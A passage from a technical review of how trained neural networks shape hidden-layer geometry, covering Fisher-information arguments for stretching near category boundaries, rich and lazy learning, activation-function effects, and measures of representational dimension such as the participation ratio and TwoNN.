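G = φ′(z₁)² w₁w₁ᵀ + … + φ′(z_N)² w_Nw_Nᵀ,

where w_j holds the incoming weights of unit j, z_j is its sum before the activation function φ, and φ′ is the slope of φ. Each unit therefore stretches the input space only along its own weight vector, and only where its activation function is steep. In an infinitely wide layer with random Gaussian weights, the contributions average out, and the magnification depends only on an input's distance from the origin. It cannot follow a category boundary, so training has to create any such pattern.

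In experiments by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, training made shallow networks magnify areas along their decision boundaries on two-dimensional tasks, and there was similar evidence for deep residual networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Area is a coarse measure, though. In the disc example above, the layer stretches distances across the boundary, but det G is 1, so the area factor would show no change. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues also found areas expanding under Barlow Twins, a training method that uses no labels, so labels are not the only possible cause of the effect.

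### Two kinds of Fisher information

A small change in an input can change its category near a boundary but hardly matters far from one. *Categorical Perception* (2020) argues that a layer optimised for classification should therefore represent inputs more finely near a boundary. To turn this intuition into a prediction, we need two quantities, one for how fast the posterior changes with the input x and one for how precisely the hidden activity determines x.

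The categorical Fisher information measures how fast the posterior changes. With P(y|x) for the probability of category y given x, and P′ for its derivative with respect to x, it is

F_cat(x) = Σ_y P′(y|x)² / P(y|x).

For two categories, let p be the probability of the first and L the log-odds. Since p′ = p(1 − p)L′, the sum simplifies to

F_cat = p(1 − p)(L′)².

If a network gives the posterior for x + δ when the true position is x, its average cross-entropy rises by about ½F_cat δ².

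Take two equally common Gaussian categories centred at −1 and +1, each with variance 1. The log-odds for the right-hand category are

L = (x + 1)²/2 − (x − 1)²/2 = 2x,

so p = 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) and F_cat = 4p(1 − p). This is 1 at x = 0, about 0.42 at x = 1 and 0.07 at x = 2. Suppose that the network mistakes its position by 0.1. At x = 0 this costs about 0.005 in extra loss, while at x = 2 it costs about 0.0004.

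The neural Fisher information, F_code, measures how precisely the hidden activity determines x. This requires noise, because without it any two different activities would be perfectly distinguishable, however close they were. If each unit has independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², then

F_code(x) = g(x)/σ²,

so the neural Fisher information is the pullback metric divided by the noise variance. An unbiased estimate of x from the noisy activity has a variance of at least 1/F_code. For the unit tanh(2x) with σ = 0.1, F_code is 400 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1. The typical error of such an estimate is therefore at least 0.05 at the first point and 0.71 at the second.

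### Why lower cross-entropy can favour stretching

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal connect the two quantities through mutual information, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let Y be the label, S the input and R the noisy hidden activity. They divide the avoidable part of the average cross-entropy into

[I(Y; S) − I(Y; R)] + (average divergence from the posterior given R to the network's output).

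The second part depends on the readout, which can remove it by giving the correct posterior for each hidden activity. The bracket is the information about the category lost between the input and the hidden layer. Training cannot change I(Y; S), so it can reduce the bracket only by increasing I(Y; R). Minimising cross-entropy therefore maximises the information that the hidden activity carries about the category.

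When the layer is wide or the noise is weak, that information is approximately

I(Y; R) ≈ I(Y; X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x)/F_code(x)] P(x) dx,

where X is the latent variable that the layer encodes and P(x) is how often each value occurs. The first term rewards encoding a variable that is relevant to the label. The second is the loss due to noise, and the earlier calculation explains its form. Noise makes the apparent position wrong by an amount δ whose average square is about 1/F_code. An error of δ costs ½F_cat δ², so the average cost is ½F_cat/F_code.

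If nothing limited F_code, the best layer would make it as large as possible everywhere. When F_code is limited, it should be larger where F_cat is large. Suppose only x = 0 and x = 2 occur, equally often, with the F_cat values from the Gaussian example. If F_code is 100 at both, the average loss is 0.0027. If it is 376 at x = 0 and 26.6 at x = 2, the loss is 0.0013, about half as much. Both layers carry the same amount of information about x, because in this regime that amount depends on the average logarithm of F_code. The second layer has a lower loss because it is more precise at x = 0, where precision has more effect on the label.

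How closely the two Fisher quantities match depends on which quantity is limited. If the limit is on how much information the activity carries about x, the optimal F_code is proportional to F_cat. If the limit is on the average of F_code, the optimal F_code is proportional to the square root of F_cat, which reduces the contrast between boundary and interior. The table shows both cases for the Gaussian example, with the stretching at x = 0 set to 1. The last column adds up the stretching from 0 to x under the first limit, which gives the distance along the path of the hidden activity.

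| x | p | F_cat | Stretching, limit on information about x | Stretching, limit on average F_code | Distance along the path from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 1.47 |

Three equal steps in x therefore move the activity by 0.87, then 0.44, then 0.17. The total distance never exceeds π/2, about 1.57, however far x moves.

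The argument rests on several assumptions:

- The categories overlap, and the posterior changes smoothly from one to the other.
- The hidden activity is noisy, but the noise is weak, and its correlations do not stop F_code from growing as the layer widens.
- The layer has many more units than there are latent variables.
- F_code is finite and is not zero along any latent direction that the formula includes.
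- Training uses the full distribution of inputs rather than a finite sample, and reaches the optimum.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal expect the qualitative conclusion to hold in more cases than the formula does. They also derive a similar formula for a single hidden unit with weak noise, so the hidden layer does not need to be wide.

The assumption of noise is harder to drop. Without noise, any reversible rearrangement of the points preserves all the information about the label, so the information argument does not favour stretching. In the Gaussian example, a noise-free linear hidden unit h = x with log-odds of 2h gives the exact posterior while stretching space equally everywhere. Dropout adds roughly the right kind of noise, but many networks train without it. Stretching near the boundary in those networks requires a different explanation, such as the loss gradient concentrating learning on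 poorly separated inputs.

Stretching also depends on the coordinate used to measure equal steps between inputs. Replacing x with a smooth, reversible function of x multiplies both Fisher quantities at each point by the same factor, but that factor can vary from point to point. Their ratio therefore stays the same, while the peak of F_code can shift to a different input. A claim about stretching needs to state which coordinate it uses, such as the disc's position in pixels.

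With several latent variables, both quantities become matrices, and the direction of stretching matters as well as its size. For K categories, the categorical matrix has at most K − 1 directions in which the posterior changes. With two categories there is only one, at right angles to the lines of equal posterior. In the disc task this direction is horizontal, so the categorical information about height is zero, and the theory does not predict that the layer will represent height precisely.

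### Tests with Gaussian categories and handwritten digits

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal first tested the theory on a case where they could calculate both matrices. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 sigmoid units on three Gaussian categories in a plane, with noise in the last hidden layer that grew with each unit's activity. After training, space stretched most at the boundaries, in the direction across them, as the categorical matrix predicted. As training went on, stretching in the perpendicular direction shrank relative to stretching in the main direction, except where all three categories overlapped. This exception also fits the theory, because the posterior there depends on both directions. They describe the agreement between the two matrices as qualitative, which is weaker than proportionality.

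For handwritten digits, the researchers used a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 256 units, again with noise in the last layer. They had no formula for the true posterior, so they built a path of 31 images that changed gradually from a 4 into a 9. To keep the intermediate images looking like digits, they interpolated in the compressed space of a separate network trained to reconstruct MNIST images. After training, the neural Fisher information, averaged over ten runs, was largest where the classifier's answer changed from 4 to 9. A path from 1 to 7 gave the same result, as did a network with four hidden layers.

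Many units responded smoothly along the 1-to-7 path despite their ReLU activation functions, and their slopes were steepest roughly in the transition region. Others did not respond there at all. The combined slopes of the responsive units produced the peak. The cosine distance between the hidden activities for neighbouring images had almost the same profile as the neural Fisher information, apart from a scale factor, and is much easier to calculate. This agreement held for noise that was independent between units, but might not hold for correlated noise.

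These tests support the predicted location and direction of stretching. They are weaker evidence about its cause, because the researchers added the noise that the theory requires and did not report a matching network trained without it. The digit experiment also used the network's own output to locate the boundary, so it could not test whether the hidden activity matched the true posterior.

### The peak can lie beside the boundary

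In the Gaussian example, F_cat is largest where the two categories are equally likely. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal show that in other cases the peak can lie elsewhere. In the formula F_cat = p(1 − p)(L′)², the factor p(1 − p) always peaks at the boundary, but the slope of the log-odds, L′, may keep growing beyond it.

F_cat peaks away from the boundary when one category is wider than the other. Suppose the centres are still at −1 and +1, but the left category has a standard deviation of 1 and the right one a standard deviation of 2. The slope of the log-odds is then 0.75x + 1.25 instead of a constant 2. The density of the narrow category falls by a larger proportion with each step to the right, so each step changes the log-odds by more. F_cat is 0.51 at the boundary, x = 0.24, and reaches its maximum of 0.70 at about x = 0.81, where the right-hand category has a probability of 0.72.

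For more concentrated categories, stretching peaks close to the boundary. With standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9, the boundary is at −0.09 and the peak is at about 0.01. In both cases, the peak is shifted from the boundary towards the wider category. A peak slightly to one side of the boundary may therefore be a sign of an efficient layer rather than a failure of training.

### From graded stretching to complete collapse

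In neural collapse, every training input in a category has the same hidden activity. Activity varies more gradually in the Gaussian table, where inputs with posteriors of 0.88 and 0.98 have clearly different activities. As the overlap between the categories disappears, the Gaussian case approaches neural collapse.

If the Gaussian centres move to −c and +c and both variances stay at 1, the log-odds become 2cx and F_cat becomes 4c²p(1 − p). Its peak height is c², and its width is proportional to 1/c. If the stretching equals √F_cat, the whole hidden path has length π for every value of c, but c changes where the inputs lie on it. With c = 1, the best possible classifier misclassifies 16% of inputs, and each category spreads over much of the path. With c = 3, the error rate falls to 0.13%, and about 98% of the right-hand category lies within 0.1 of one end. The other category is equally concentrated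 at the opposite end. Almost all the stretching then happens in the gap between them, which contains very few inputs.

Overlapping categories, a training set too large to memorise and early stopping all favour the graded arrangement, because each keeps the network's outputs closer to the posterior. Noise in the inputs can have a similar effect. Brandon and colleagues trained networks to classify pairs of angles, and report that noisier training inputs led to a flatter posterior at the output and a less curved surface of hidden activity. Non-overlapping categories and prolonged training on a set the network has memorised both favour collapse, provided the layers before the readout are flexible enough to bring the activity for each category together.

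A layer that collapses each category to a point can still stretch space near the boundary. If the layer is continuous and the two points are far apart, the activity has to cover the distance between them somewhere along any path from one category to the other. A peak in stretching between a 4 and a 9 therefore doesn't show whether the layer is collapsed or graded, but ambiguous inputs can. In a graded layer, inputs on the same side of the boundary with posteriors of 0.7 and 0.95 have noticeably different activities, while a layer that has collapsed over the whole category gives them the same activity.

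## How starting weights and activation functions change the result

Two networks that classify the same data equally well can arrange their hidden activity differently if they started from different weights or use different activation functions. Gradient descent can reduce the loss by changing the hidden layer, the readout or both. Researchers call learning rich when it reshapes the hidden layer, and lazy when the hidden layer stays close to its random starting state and training fits the data mostly by changing the readout.

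### Why the size of the starting weights matters

The smallest example has one input x, one linear hidden unit with incoming weight a, and a readout weight b, so the output is abx. A small change in either weight changes the output in proportion to the other weight, so the speed at which each weight changes during training depends on the other.

Suppose the task requires ab = 0.45. If a starts at 3 and b at 0, b moves quickly and a hardly moves, which is called lazy learning. Gradient descent in very small steps keeps a² − b² constant, so training ends at a = 3.004 and b = 0.15. If both weights start at 0.03, the learning is rich, because both have to grow to 0.67 and the hidden unit's response to every input grows more than twentyfold.

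The result depends on the relative size of the layers' starting weights as well as their overall size. When the hidden weight starts at a = 0 and the readout weight at b = 3, nearly all the change during training is in the hidden weight. *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026) likewise associates rich learning with readout weights that start larger than the hidden weights.

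A wide layer can also learn lazily when its weights are large, because tiny changes in many of them add up to a large change in the output. The network can then fit the labels before any hidden point has moved far. Rescaling the output has a similar effect in networks of ordinary width. The review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) explains that a larger output scale makes training lazier and a smaller one makes it richer.

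### The growth of one learned direction

Brandon and colleagues work out how fast a network learns a task with two angles, θ₁ and θ₂. The network receives them as four numbers, (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂). The possible pairs of angles form a torus, the surface of a ring. In the AND version, the label is 1 if both angles lie between 0° and 180°, and 0 otherwise.

A linear network trained with squared error can use only correlations between the inputs and the label. Both cosines have a correlation of zero with the label, because each is positive as often as negative when the label is 1. The average product of each sine with the label is 1/(2π), about 0.16. The network therefore learns a single direction, sin θ₁ + sin θ₂. Let u be the strength of this direction in the output, which is the product of a hidden part and a readout part. If the two parts start out equal, then

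τ du/dt = u(S − u),

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate and S is the final strength. For this task S = √2/π, about 0.45. The factor u makes growth slow while both parts are small, and the factor S − u ends it when the direction is fully learned. Starting from u₀, the direction reaches half its final strength after

t = (τ/S) log((S − u₀)/u₀).

| Starting strength u₀ | Time to half strength | Share learned by 5τ | Growth of the hidden part |
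|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13.6τ | 2% | 21-fold |
| 0.1 | 2.8τ | 73% | 2.1-fold |

The hidden part at least doubles from both starts, so neither is fully lazy, but the smaller start requires far more change and takes almost five times as long. Someone who stopped training both networks at 5τ might conclude that the slower one's hidden layer does not learn.

Small starting weights also make a network learn strong directions before weak ones. Suppose a second, independent direction has S = 0.225 and both directions start at 0.001. When the stronger direction is half learned, the weaker one has reached only 9% of its final strength. A network's geometry can therefore be simple partway through training because the network has not yet learned the rest of the task.

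In the idealised solution of Brandon and colleagues, hidden weights at right angles to the learned direction receive no gradient, so they keep their starting values. The pullback metric, which measures how far hidden activity moves when an angle changes, is therefore the sum of a learned part and a part left over from the starting weights. The leftover part is negligible when the starting weights are small, but it can dominate when they are large, even after the network has learned the task. The growth law closely matched a simulated linear network, but for a tanh network it was a reasonable approximation only early in training.

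### Folding a torus to compute XOR

A linear network cannot solve the XOR version of the task, where the label is 1 if exactly one of the two angles lies between 0° and 180°. Four tanh units are enough, and suitable weights can be found by hand. Let p = sin θ₁ + sin θ₂ and q = sin θ₁ − sin θ₂, and take the units

tanh(p + 1), tanh(p − 1), tanh(q + 1), tanh(q − 1)

with readout weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. The first pair of units contributes a bump that is highest at p = 0, and the second pair subtracts the same bump in q. If the two sines have opposite signs, p is closer to zero than q is, so the score is positive. If they have the same sign, the score is negative. With sines of 0.5 and −0.5 the score is 0.56, and with 0.5 and 0.5 it is −0.56.

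This solution gives the cosines no weight. When Brandon and colleagues trained a network with four tanh units by gradient descent on cross-entropy, its weights on the two cosines also ended close to zero. Without the cosine, angles with the same sine, such as 30° and 150°, land on the same hidden point. The circle therefore folds into a line segment that turns back on itself at 90° and 270°, the angles farthest from where the label changes. The curvature of the hidden surface, which is zero everywhere on the original torus, becomes extremely large at these folds.

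The fold stretches space unevenly even without tanh. A linear unit 2 sin θ has a slope of 2 cos θ, which is 2 at the boundary (0°), 1.41 at 45° and 0 at the fold (90°). Tanh makes the stretching more uneven. The slope of tanh(2 sin θ) is also 2 at the boundary, but only 0.30 at 45°. In the trained network, too, space stretched near the boundaries and shrank farther from them.

The hidden layer can also stretch space where the final label stays the same. Brandon and colleagues repeated the experiment with AND and OR labels, and with inputs on a plane as well as on a torus. The hidden layer stretched space wherever either input variable crossed its own boundary, while the output stretched it only where the label changed. In the AND task, for example, the label is 0 on both sides of θ₁ = 0° when θ₂ is 270°. The hidden layer can still separate the two sides, because it represents an intermediate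 step of the computation.

Depth changes where this step takes place. Brandon and colleagues compared XOR networks with one and two hidden layers, which reached similar accuracy. In the networks with two hidden layers, the first mostly turned each angle into a nearly binary variable, as in the AND and OR networks, and later layers computed the logic. A single hidden layer had to do both, and its stretching had additional peaks and troughs around the boundaries. Each unit in the hand-built solution depends on both angles, which shows how one layer can combine the two operations.

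### Rich and lazy versions of the same network

To isolate the effect of starting weights, Brandon and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on XOR, drawing the initial weights from either a narrow or a wide distribution. They withheld a square region of the torus from training, then tested the networks on it. The networks with small initial weights (rich) classified this region correctly, but those with large initial weights (lazy) did not.

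The fold may explain this, because a network that has dropped the cosines maps an unseen angle of 150° to the same hidden point as an angle of 30° seen in training, and so gives both the same answer. A lazy layer still keeps these angles apart, so training on one has much less effect on the answer for the other. However, folding helps only because the labels have the same symmetry. If 30° and 150° had different labels, a network that had folded them together would have to undo the fold to learn the difference.

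The weights support this account. The rich networks did not use the irrelevant inputs, even with 100 units, while the lazy ones kept nearly random projections of all four inputs. Across ten random starts, the rich networks had a lower participation ratio, which is roughly the number of directions that carry the spread. For comparison, the four inputs have equal variance and a ratio of 4, while the two sines alone have a ratio of 2. Curvature peaked at the folds in the rich networks, while the lazy networks' surfaces were mostly flat, with small peaks of curvature in random places.

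Robustness depended on the kind of noise. When Brandon and colleagues perturbed the angles themselves, accuracy fell equally in both kinds of network, because they had learned almost the same mapping from angles to labels. When they placed the torus in a larger input space and added noise in every direction, the rich networks were more accurate. This advantage grew with the number of input dimensions, because a layer that doesn't respond to irrelevant directions also doesn't respond to noise along them.

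Noise in the angles during training also changes the geometry. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 radians, an input observed 0.1 radians inside the upper half of a circle has a 0.69 probability of really belonging there. With a standard deviation of 0.5 radians, the probability falls to 0.58. Brandon and colleagues found that their networks' outputs closely matched such posterior probabilities. With more noise, the hidden layer stretched less at the boundaries, and the curvature near the folds became negative. A rounded hidden surface can therefore be an appropriate response to uncertain inputs rather than a sign of lazy learning.

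Differences between rich and lazy networks are easy to miss in an ordinary plot. In *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026) trained one-layer tanh classifiers on points from a square. The hidden activities of rich and lazy networks looked alike when projected onto their main directions of spread. They were also almost identical under Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of points to match another as closely as possible.

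Their alternative compares the pullback metrics of two networks at each input. It finds the directions in which one network stretches most and least relative to the other, and computes 1 − √(λ_min/λ_max), where each λ is the ratio of the two networks' squared stretching in one of those directions. If one layer preserves distances and another doubles horizontal steps and halves vertical ones, the λ values are 4 and 1/4 and the distance is 0.75. By this measure, rich and lazy networks differed more from each other than networks of the same type with different seeds did. The rich networks had stretched space near the boundaries, while each lazy network stayed close to its own untrained geometry. But the measure ignores differences in overall stretching, so it would always be zero with a single latent variable.

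### Tanh and ReLU layers keep different things

Tanh levels off for both large positive and large negative sums, while ReLU is flat only on the negative side. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) found in *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* that this difference strongly affects how much of the input's structure a hidden layer preserves. They placed four clusters at random in the input space, gave two of them one label and two the other, and trained networks with one hidden layer. Both kinds of network classified accurately, but the hidden activity in tanh networks came to reflect mainly the two labels, while in ReLU networks it still reflected the four clusters.

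Alleman and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to separate the clusters into groupings the network had not learned, such as one cluster from each label against the other two. During training, these groupings became harder to separate linearly in tanh layers and easier in ReLU layers.

This happens because the gradient changes a unit's incoming weights in proportion to the slope of the activation function at each input. Suppose a unit should respond to clusters 1 and 2, which share a label, and its summed input is currently 2 for cluster 1 and −0.5 for cluster 2. With ReLU, the slopes are 1 and 0, so cluster 2 has no influence on the weights and the unit specialises further in cluster 1. With tanh, the slopes are 0.07 and 0.79, so if the errors are equal, cluster 2 has about eleven times as much influence as cluster 1. The tanh unit therefore learns to respond to cluster 2 as well, and ends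 up responding similarly to both.

Alleman and colleagues used two modified activation functions to test whether the difference between tanh and ReLU networks comes mainly from tanh levelling off on both sides or from the functions' shapes near zero. When they capped ReLU at 1, so that it also levelled off on both sides, the networks behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. Levelling off on both sides is therefore the main cause of the difference in these tasks.

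The effect of the activation function also depends on the inputs. When the four clusters sat at the corners of a square and opposite corners shared a label (a discrete XOR), neither tanh nor ReLU networks produced a hidden layer that mirrored the labels. Once the labels became even slightly linearly separable, tanh layers discarded most of the input structure, while ReLU layers changed gradually. Above a certain level of noise in the training inputs, tanh layers kept the input structure too. This level was higher when the labels were more separable.

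The difference between tanh and ReLU also appeared in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in convolutional networks trained on photographs, though its size varied. The activation function is only one influence. When Yang and colleagues merged pairs of photograph categories, ResNet kept the original categories apart and VGG did not, although both normally use ReLU.

The activation function also affects how category information is spread across hidden units. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Coding schemes in neural networks learning classification tasks*, analysed wide networks in the rich regime. In one test, they trained 500 hidden units to sort 500 mutually orthogonal inputs into three categories. With ReLU, three units carried most of the information, one per category, and the responses of the rest depended little on the label. With an S-shaped function, a large group of units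 shared each response pattern, such as activity for two categories but not the third. In a linear network with two hidden layers, every unit responded to every category to a different degree.

The three activation functions still produced much the same pairwise similarities between inputs. The squared length of the activity is 100 whether one unit responds to a category with strength 10 or 100 units each respond with strength 1. Distances between hidden points therefore can't show whether one unit or a hundred represent a category.

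In van Meegen and Sompolinsky's experiment, similarities mainly followed the labels even in ReLU layers. This doesn't contradict Alleman and colleagues' finding that ReLU layers keep input structure, because that finding is about particular tasks and training methods, and the set-ups differ. Van Meegen and Sompolinsky used 500 inputs with no clusters to preserve, and trained for a long time with squared error, added noise, and a readout-weight penalty that grew with the training set.

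Van Meegen and Sompolinsky also found that rich learning gave linear networks strong category structure in the hidden layer, but these networks made the same average prediction as lazy networks, with less variation around it. Strong structure in the hidden layer is therefore not enough to show that a network has learned a better rule.

### More than two kinds of learning

The division into rich and lazy learning treats a network's regime as a single setting, and recent work has found this too simple. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, varied the output scale of two-layer networks and measured the cloud of hidden points for each category. They summarised separability by manifold capacity, which is higher when random projections can squeeze the clouds into fewer dimensions without making them inseparable. It is approximately

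(1 + 1/R²)/D,

where R is the radius of a cloud relative to its distance from the origin and D is its effective dimension.

As learning became richer, R and D both fell at first, but in still richer networks R rose while D kept falling. Capacity can increase in both phases. For example, it rises from 0.2 at R = 1 and D = 10 to 0.29 at R = 1.5 and D = 5, even though the clouds are wider. Richer learning therefore doesn't always mean tighter clusters, and a measure of spread within categories alone could rank the networks in the wrong order.

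Richer learning is not always more useful for new tasks. Chou and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then fitted new readouts for the categories in CIFAR-100. Accuracy on the new categories rose as training became richer but dropped sharply at the richest settings, although accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) also finds that intermediate regimes generalise best for some tasks.

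Other work divides the regimes more finely. *A prism hierarchy of learning regimes in large linear autoencoders* (2026) identifies five basic regimes in linear networks trained to reproduce their inputs. The regime depends on input size, hidden width, the amount of data and the starting scale. According to *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations*, different directions in the same network can be in different regimes. A single label such as "rich" may therefore describe only the directions that dominate the measurement.

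### What to report before crediting the labels

The most direct comparison is with an untrained copy of the network that has the same seed, because the labels have not affected it. Every input on the torus is the same distance from the origin, so a very wide layer with random Gaussian weights stretches the torus equally everywhere. A consistent peak in stretching at the boundary must therefore come from training. With only four units, random weights can produce peaks by chance, so one untrained network is not enough.

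Starting weights can also make the amount of change during training misleading. Chou and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves, from starting weights of different rank. All of them ended with about the same capacity, but those with high-rank starting weights changed less because they began with more capacity, and their activity already separated the categories better. Their final geometry still differed from the other networks' geometry. Reporting only the change or only the final state would have missed part of this result.

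A stronger test is to keep the seed and change the labels. Brandon and colleagues show that rotating the category boundaries on the torus rotates the best hidden weights by the same angle. If the boundaries rotate by 90°, the network should keep the cosines and drop the sines. Geometry that rotates with the boundaries depends on the labels; otherwise, it comes from the inputs, the architecture or the starting weights.

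The result holds for one training set-up, so a report needs to give the activation function, the number of hidden layers and which of them were measured. It should also state the starting scale of each layer's weights and any factor applied to the output, since "small initialisation" doesn't specify which layer's weights were small. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026), which multiplied all starting weights by factors between 0.001 and 2, warns that varying this scale also changes how easily the network can be optimised, so differences in the result may not be due to geometry alone.

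Networks with different starting scales learn at different speeds, so the number of training steps alone does not show how far training has progressed. Measuring hidden-layer geometry at several times, alongside the loss, can distinguish a lazy network from a rich one that is still in its slow initial phase. The measurements should continue after accuracy levels off. In a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, Chou and colleagues saw the category clouds first contract, then become more aligned, and later move apart, although accuracy levelled off early. Repeating the measurements over several seeds shows which features recur. Alleman and colleagues used 20 seeds for their cluster experiments.

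## What the dimension of a hidden layer means and how it is measured

In the XOR experiments, the hidden layers of rich networks had fewer dimensions than those of lazy ones, as measured by participation ratio. But "dimension" can mean at least four different things here, and their values often differ for the same layer.

### Four numbers for one layer

The hidden width is the number of units in the layer. The linear dimension is the number of straight directions over which the activity spreads. The intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface the activity occupies, which may be curved. Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux (2025), in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, define it locally: a surface has intrinsic dimension d if d coordinates can describe the neighbourhood of every point. A fourth measure is the number of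 directions the readout uses, which is at most K − 1 for K classes.

Suppose the input is an angle θ, and two of 100 hidden units have the activities cos θ and sin θ while the rest stay at zero. The activity forms a ring. One angle locates any point on it, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The ring spans a plane, so its linear dimension is 2. If the label depends on whether the point lies in the upper or lower half of the ring, the readout needs only one direction, that of sin θ. Tilting the ring so that all 100 units respond would not change any of these numbers.

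The labels can also raise the linear dimension. For example, if a single variable x runs from 0 to 4, with category boundaries at 1, 2 and 3, one hidden unit, h = x, is enough to classify it. The logits h, 2h − 1, 3h − 3 and 4h − 6 are each the largest in their own interval, so the linear dimension, the intrinsic dimension and the number of readout directions are all 1. If a deep network trains on the same data until it collapses, its four class means form a simplex arrangement, here a regular tetrahedron, which spans three linear dimensions. These three dimensions come from the number of categories, since the data had only one variable.

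A network with one hidden layer can't produce this tetrahedron. As in the number-line example, no unit's output can both rise and fall as x increases, so categories 1 and 3 always lie farther apart than either does from category 2, whereas in the tetrahedron all three distances are equal. Three steep S-shaped units that switch on at 1, 2 and 3 give a staircase instead, with class means close to (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The staircase also spans three dimensions, though less evenly.

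### The participation ratio

To measure how evenly activity fills its dimensions, one starts with the covariance matrix of the hidden units. Its eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … are the variances of the activity along a set of perpendicular directions, the principal components. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The participation ratio, a measure of dimension, is the square of the sum of the covariance matrix's eigenvalues, divided by the sum of their squares. If m directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is exactly m. For a layer with eigenvalues 5, 4, 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 10 and the sum of squares is 41.5, so the ratio is 100/41.5, or about 2.4. The activity spans four dimensions, but most of its variance lies in two. Another common measure is the number of principal components needed to reach 90% of the variance, which is 2 here.

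| Activity in a layer of 100 units | Linear dimensions spanned | Participation ratio | Intrinsic dimension | Directions the readout uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, two categories | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One variable on a straight line, four categories | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same categories, collapsed to a staircase | 3 | 1.9 | 0 | up to 3 |
| The same categories, collapsed to a tetrahedron | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

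The collapsed rows have intrinsic dimension 0 because their points are isolated and no coordinate varies within a category. If the layer's activity changes continuously with the input, inputs near the category boundaries still trace one-dimensional paths between the points.

Hidden-layer activity can have a low participation ratio and still vary along many directions. If one direction has a variance of 100 and 99 others each have a variance of 1, the ratio is only 3.9, but the readout could still depend on any of the 99.

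### Estimating intrinsic dimension from two neighbours

The participation ratio of the ring is 2 because a covariance matrix contains no information about the ring's curvature. One can estimate the intrinsic dimension from distances between neighbouring points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced TwoNN, an estimator that needs only two distances per point: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest.

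A point's first and second nearest neighbours lie at distances r₁ and r₂. If points are spread evenly at this scale, the first neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. A ball of radius r₁ takes up a share (r₁/r₂)^d of that volume, where d is the intrinsic dimension, so the probability that the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ exceeds m is m^(−d). Half of all ratios exceed 2 on a line, compared with about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. The density of points cancels out, so crowded and sparse regions give the same distribution of ratios.

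Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, write down the likelihood of N such ratios, d^N times the product of all μ^(−(d+1)). Setting the slope of its logarithm to zero gives N/d = Σ log μ, so the estimate is

d = N / (log μ₁ + … + log μ_N).

Suppose five points have the ratios 1.2, 1.5, 1.1, 2.0 and 1.4. Their natural logarithms are 0.18, 0.41, 0.10, 0.69 and 0.34, which add up to 1.71 before rounding, so the estimated dimension is 5/1.71, or about 2.9.

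Five points are too few to estimate the dimension reliably, however. Even if the five ratios were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from 0.9 to 6.0. Changing one ratio from 2.0 to 1.05 would raise the estimate to 4.7. With so few points, the ratios are also not independent, because points share neighbours, and a point's neighbours may be so far away that the density varies over that distance. With 500 independent ratios, the interval would extend only about 9% either side of the estimate, if the other assumptions held.

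Facco and colleagues use a slightly different calculation, which fits a straight line to the distribution of the ratios and leaves out the largest 10%. With 2,500 points, it estimated a dimension of 13.9 for a 14-dimensional cube without edges and 2.01 for a Swiss roll (a rolled-up sheet). Leaving out the largest ratios mattered most for a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, raising the estimate from 6 to 22.

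### How the measurements fail

TwoNN works poorly on a collapsed layer. Suppose four categories have 500 points each, gathered in tight clusters with a little noise left in 20 directions. Every point's two nearest neighbours are in its own cluster, so the estimate reflects the noise and comes out near 20, whether the clusters form a tetrahedron or lie along a line. Shrinking every cluster a thousandfold doesn't change the estimate, because r₁ and r₂ shrink by the same factor. The participation ratio, however, approaches 3 for the tetrahedron as the clusters shrink. If two activities are exactly equal, r₁ is 0 and μ is undefined.

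The estimate also fails when inputs are evenly spaced, a particular risk in toy experiments. If an experimenter moves a disc in equal steps, the two nearest neighbours of each position are almost equally far away, so μ is close to 1, its logarithm is close to 0, and the estimate becomes very large. *IdEst* (2026) gives the example of 200 points spaced evenly along a helix, which is a one-dimensional curve. TwoNN and an older maximum-likelihood estimator both fail on it, and the TwoNN estimate diverges to infinity as the number of points grows. Drawing the positions at random avoids the problem.

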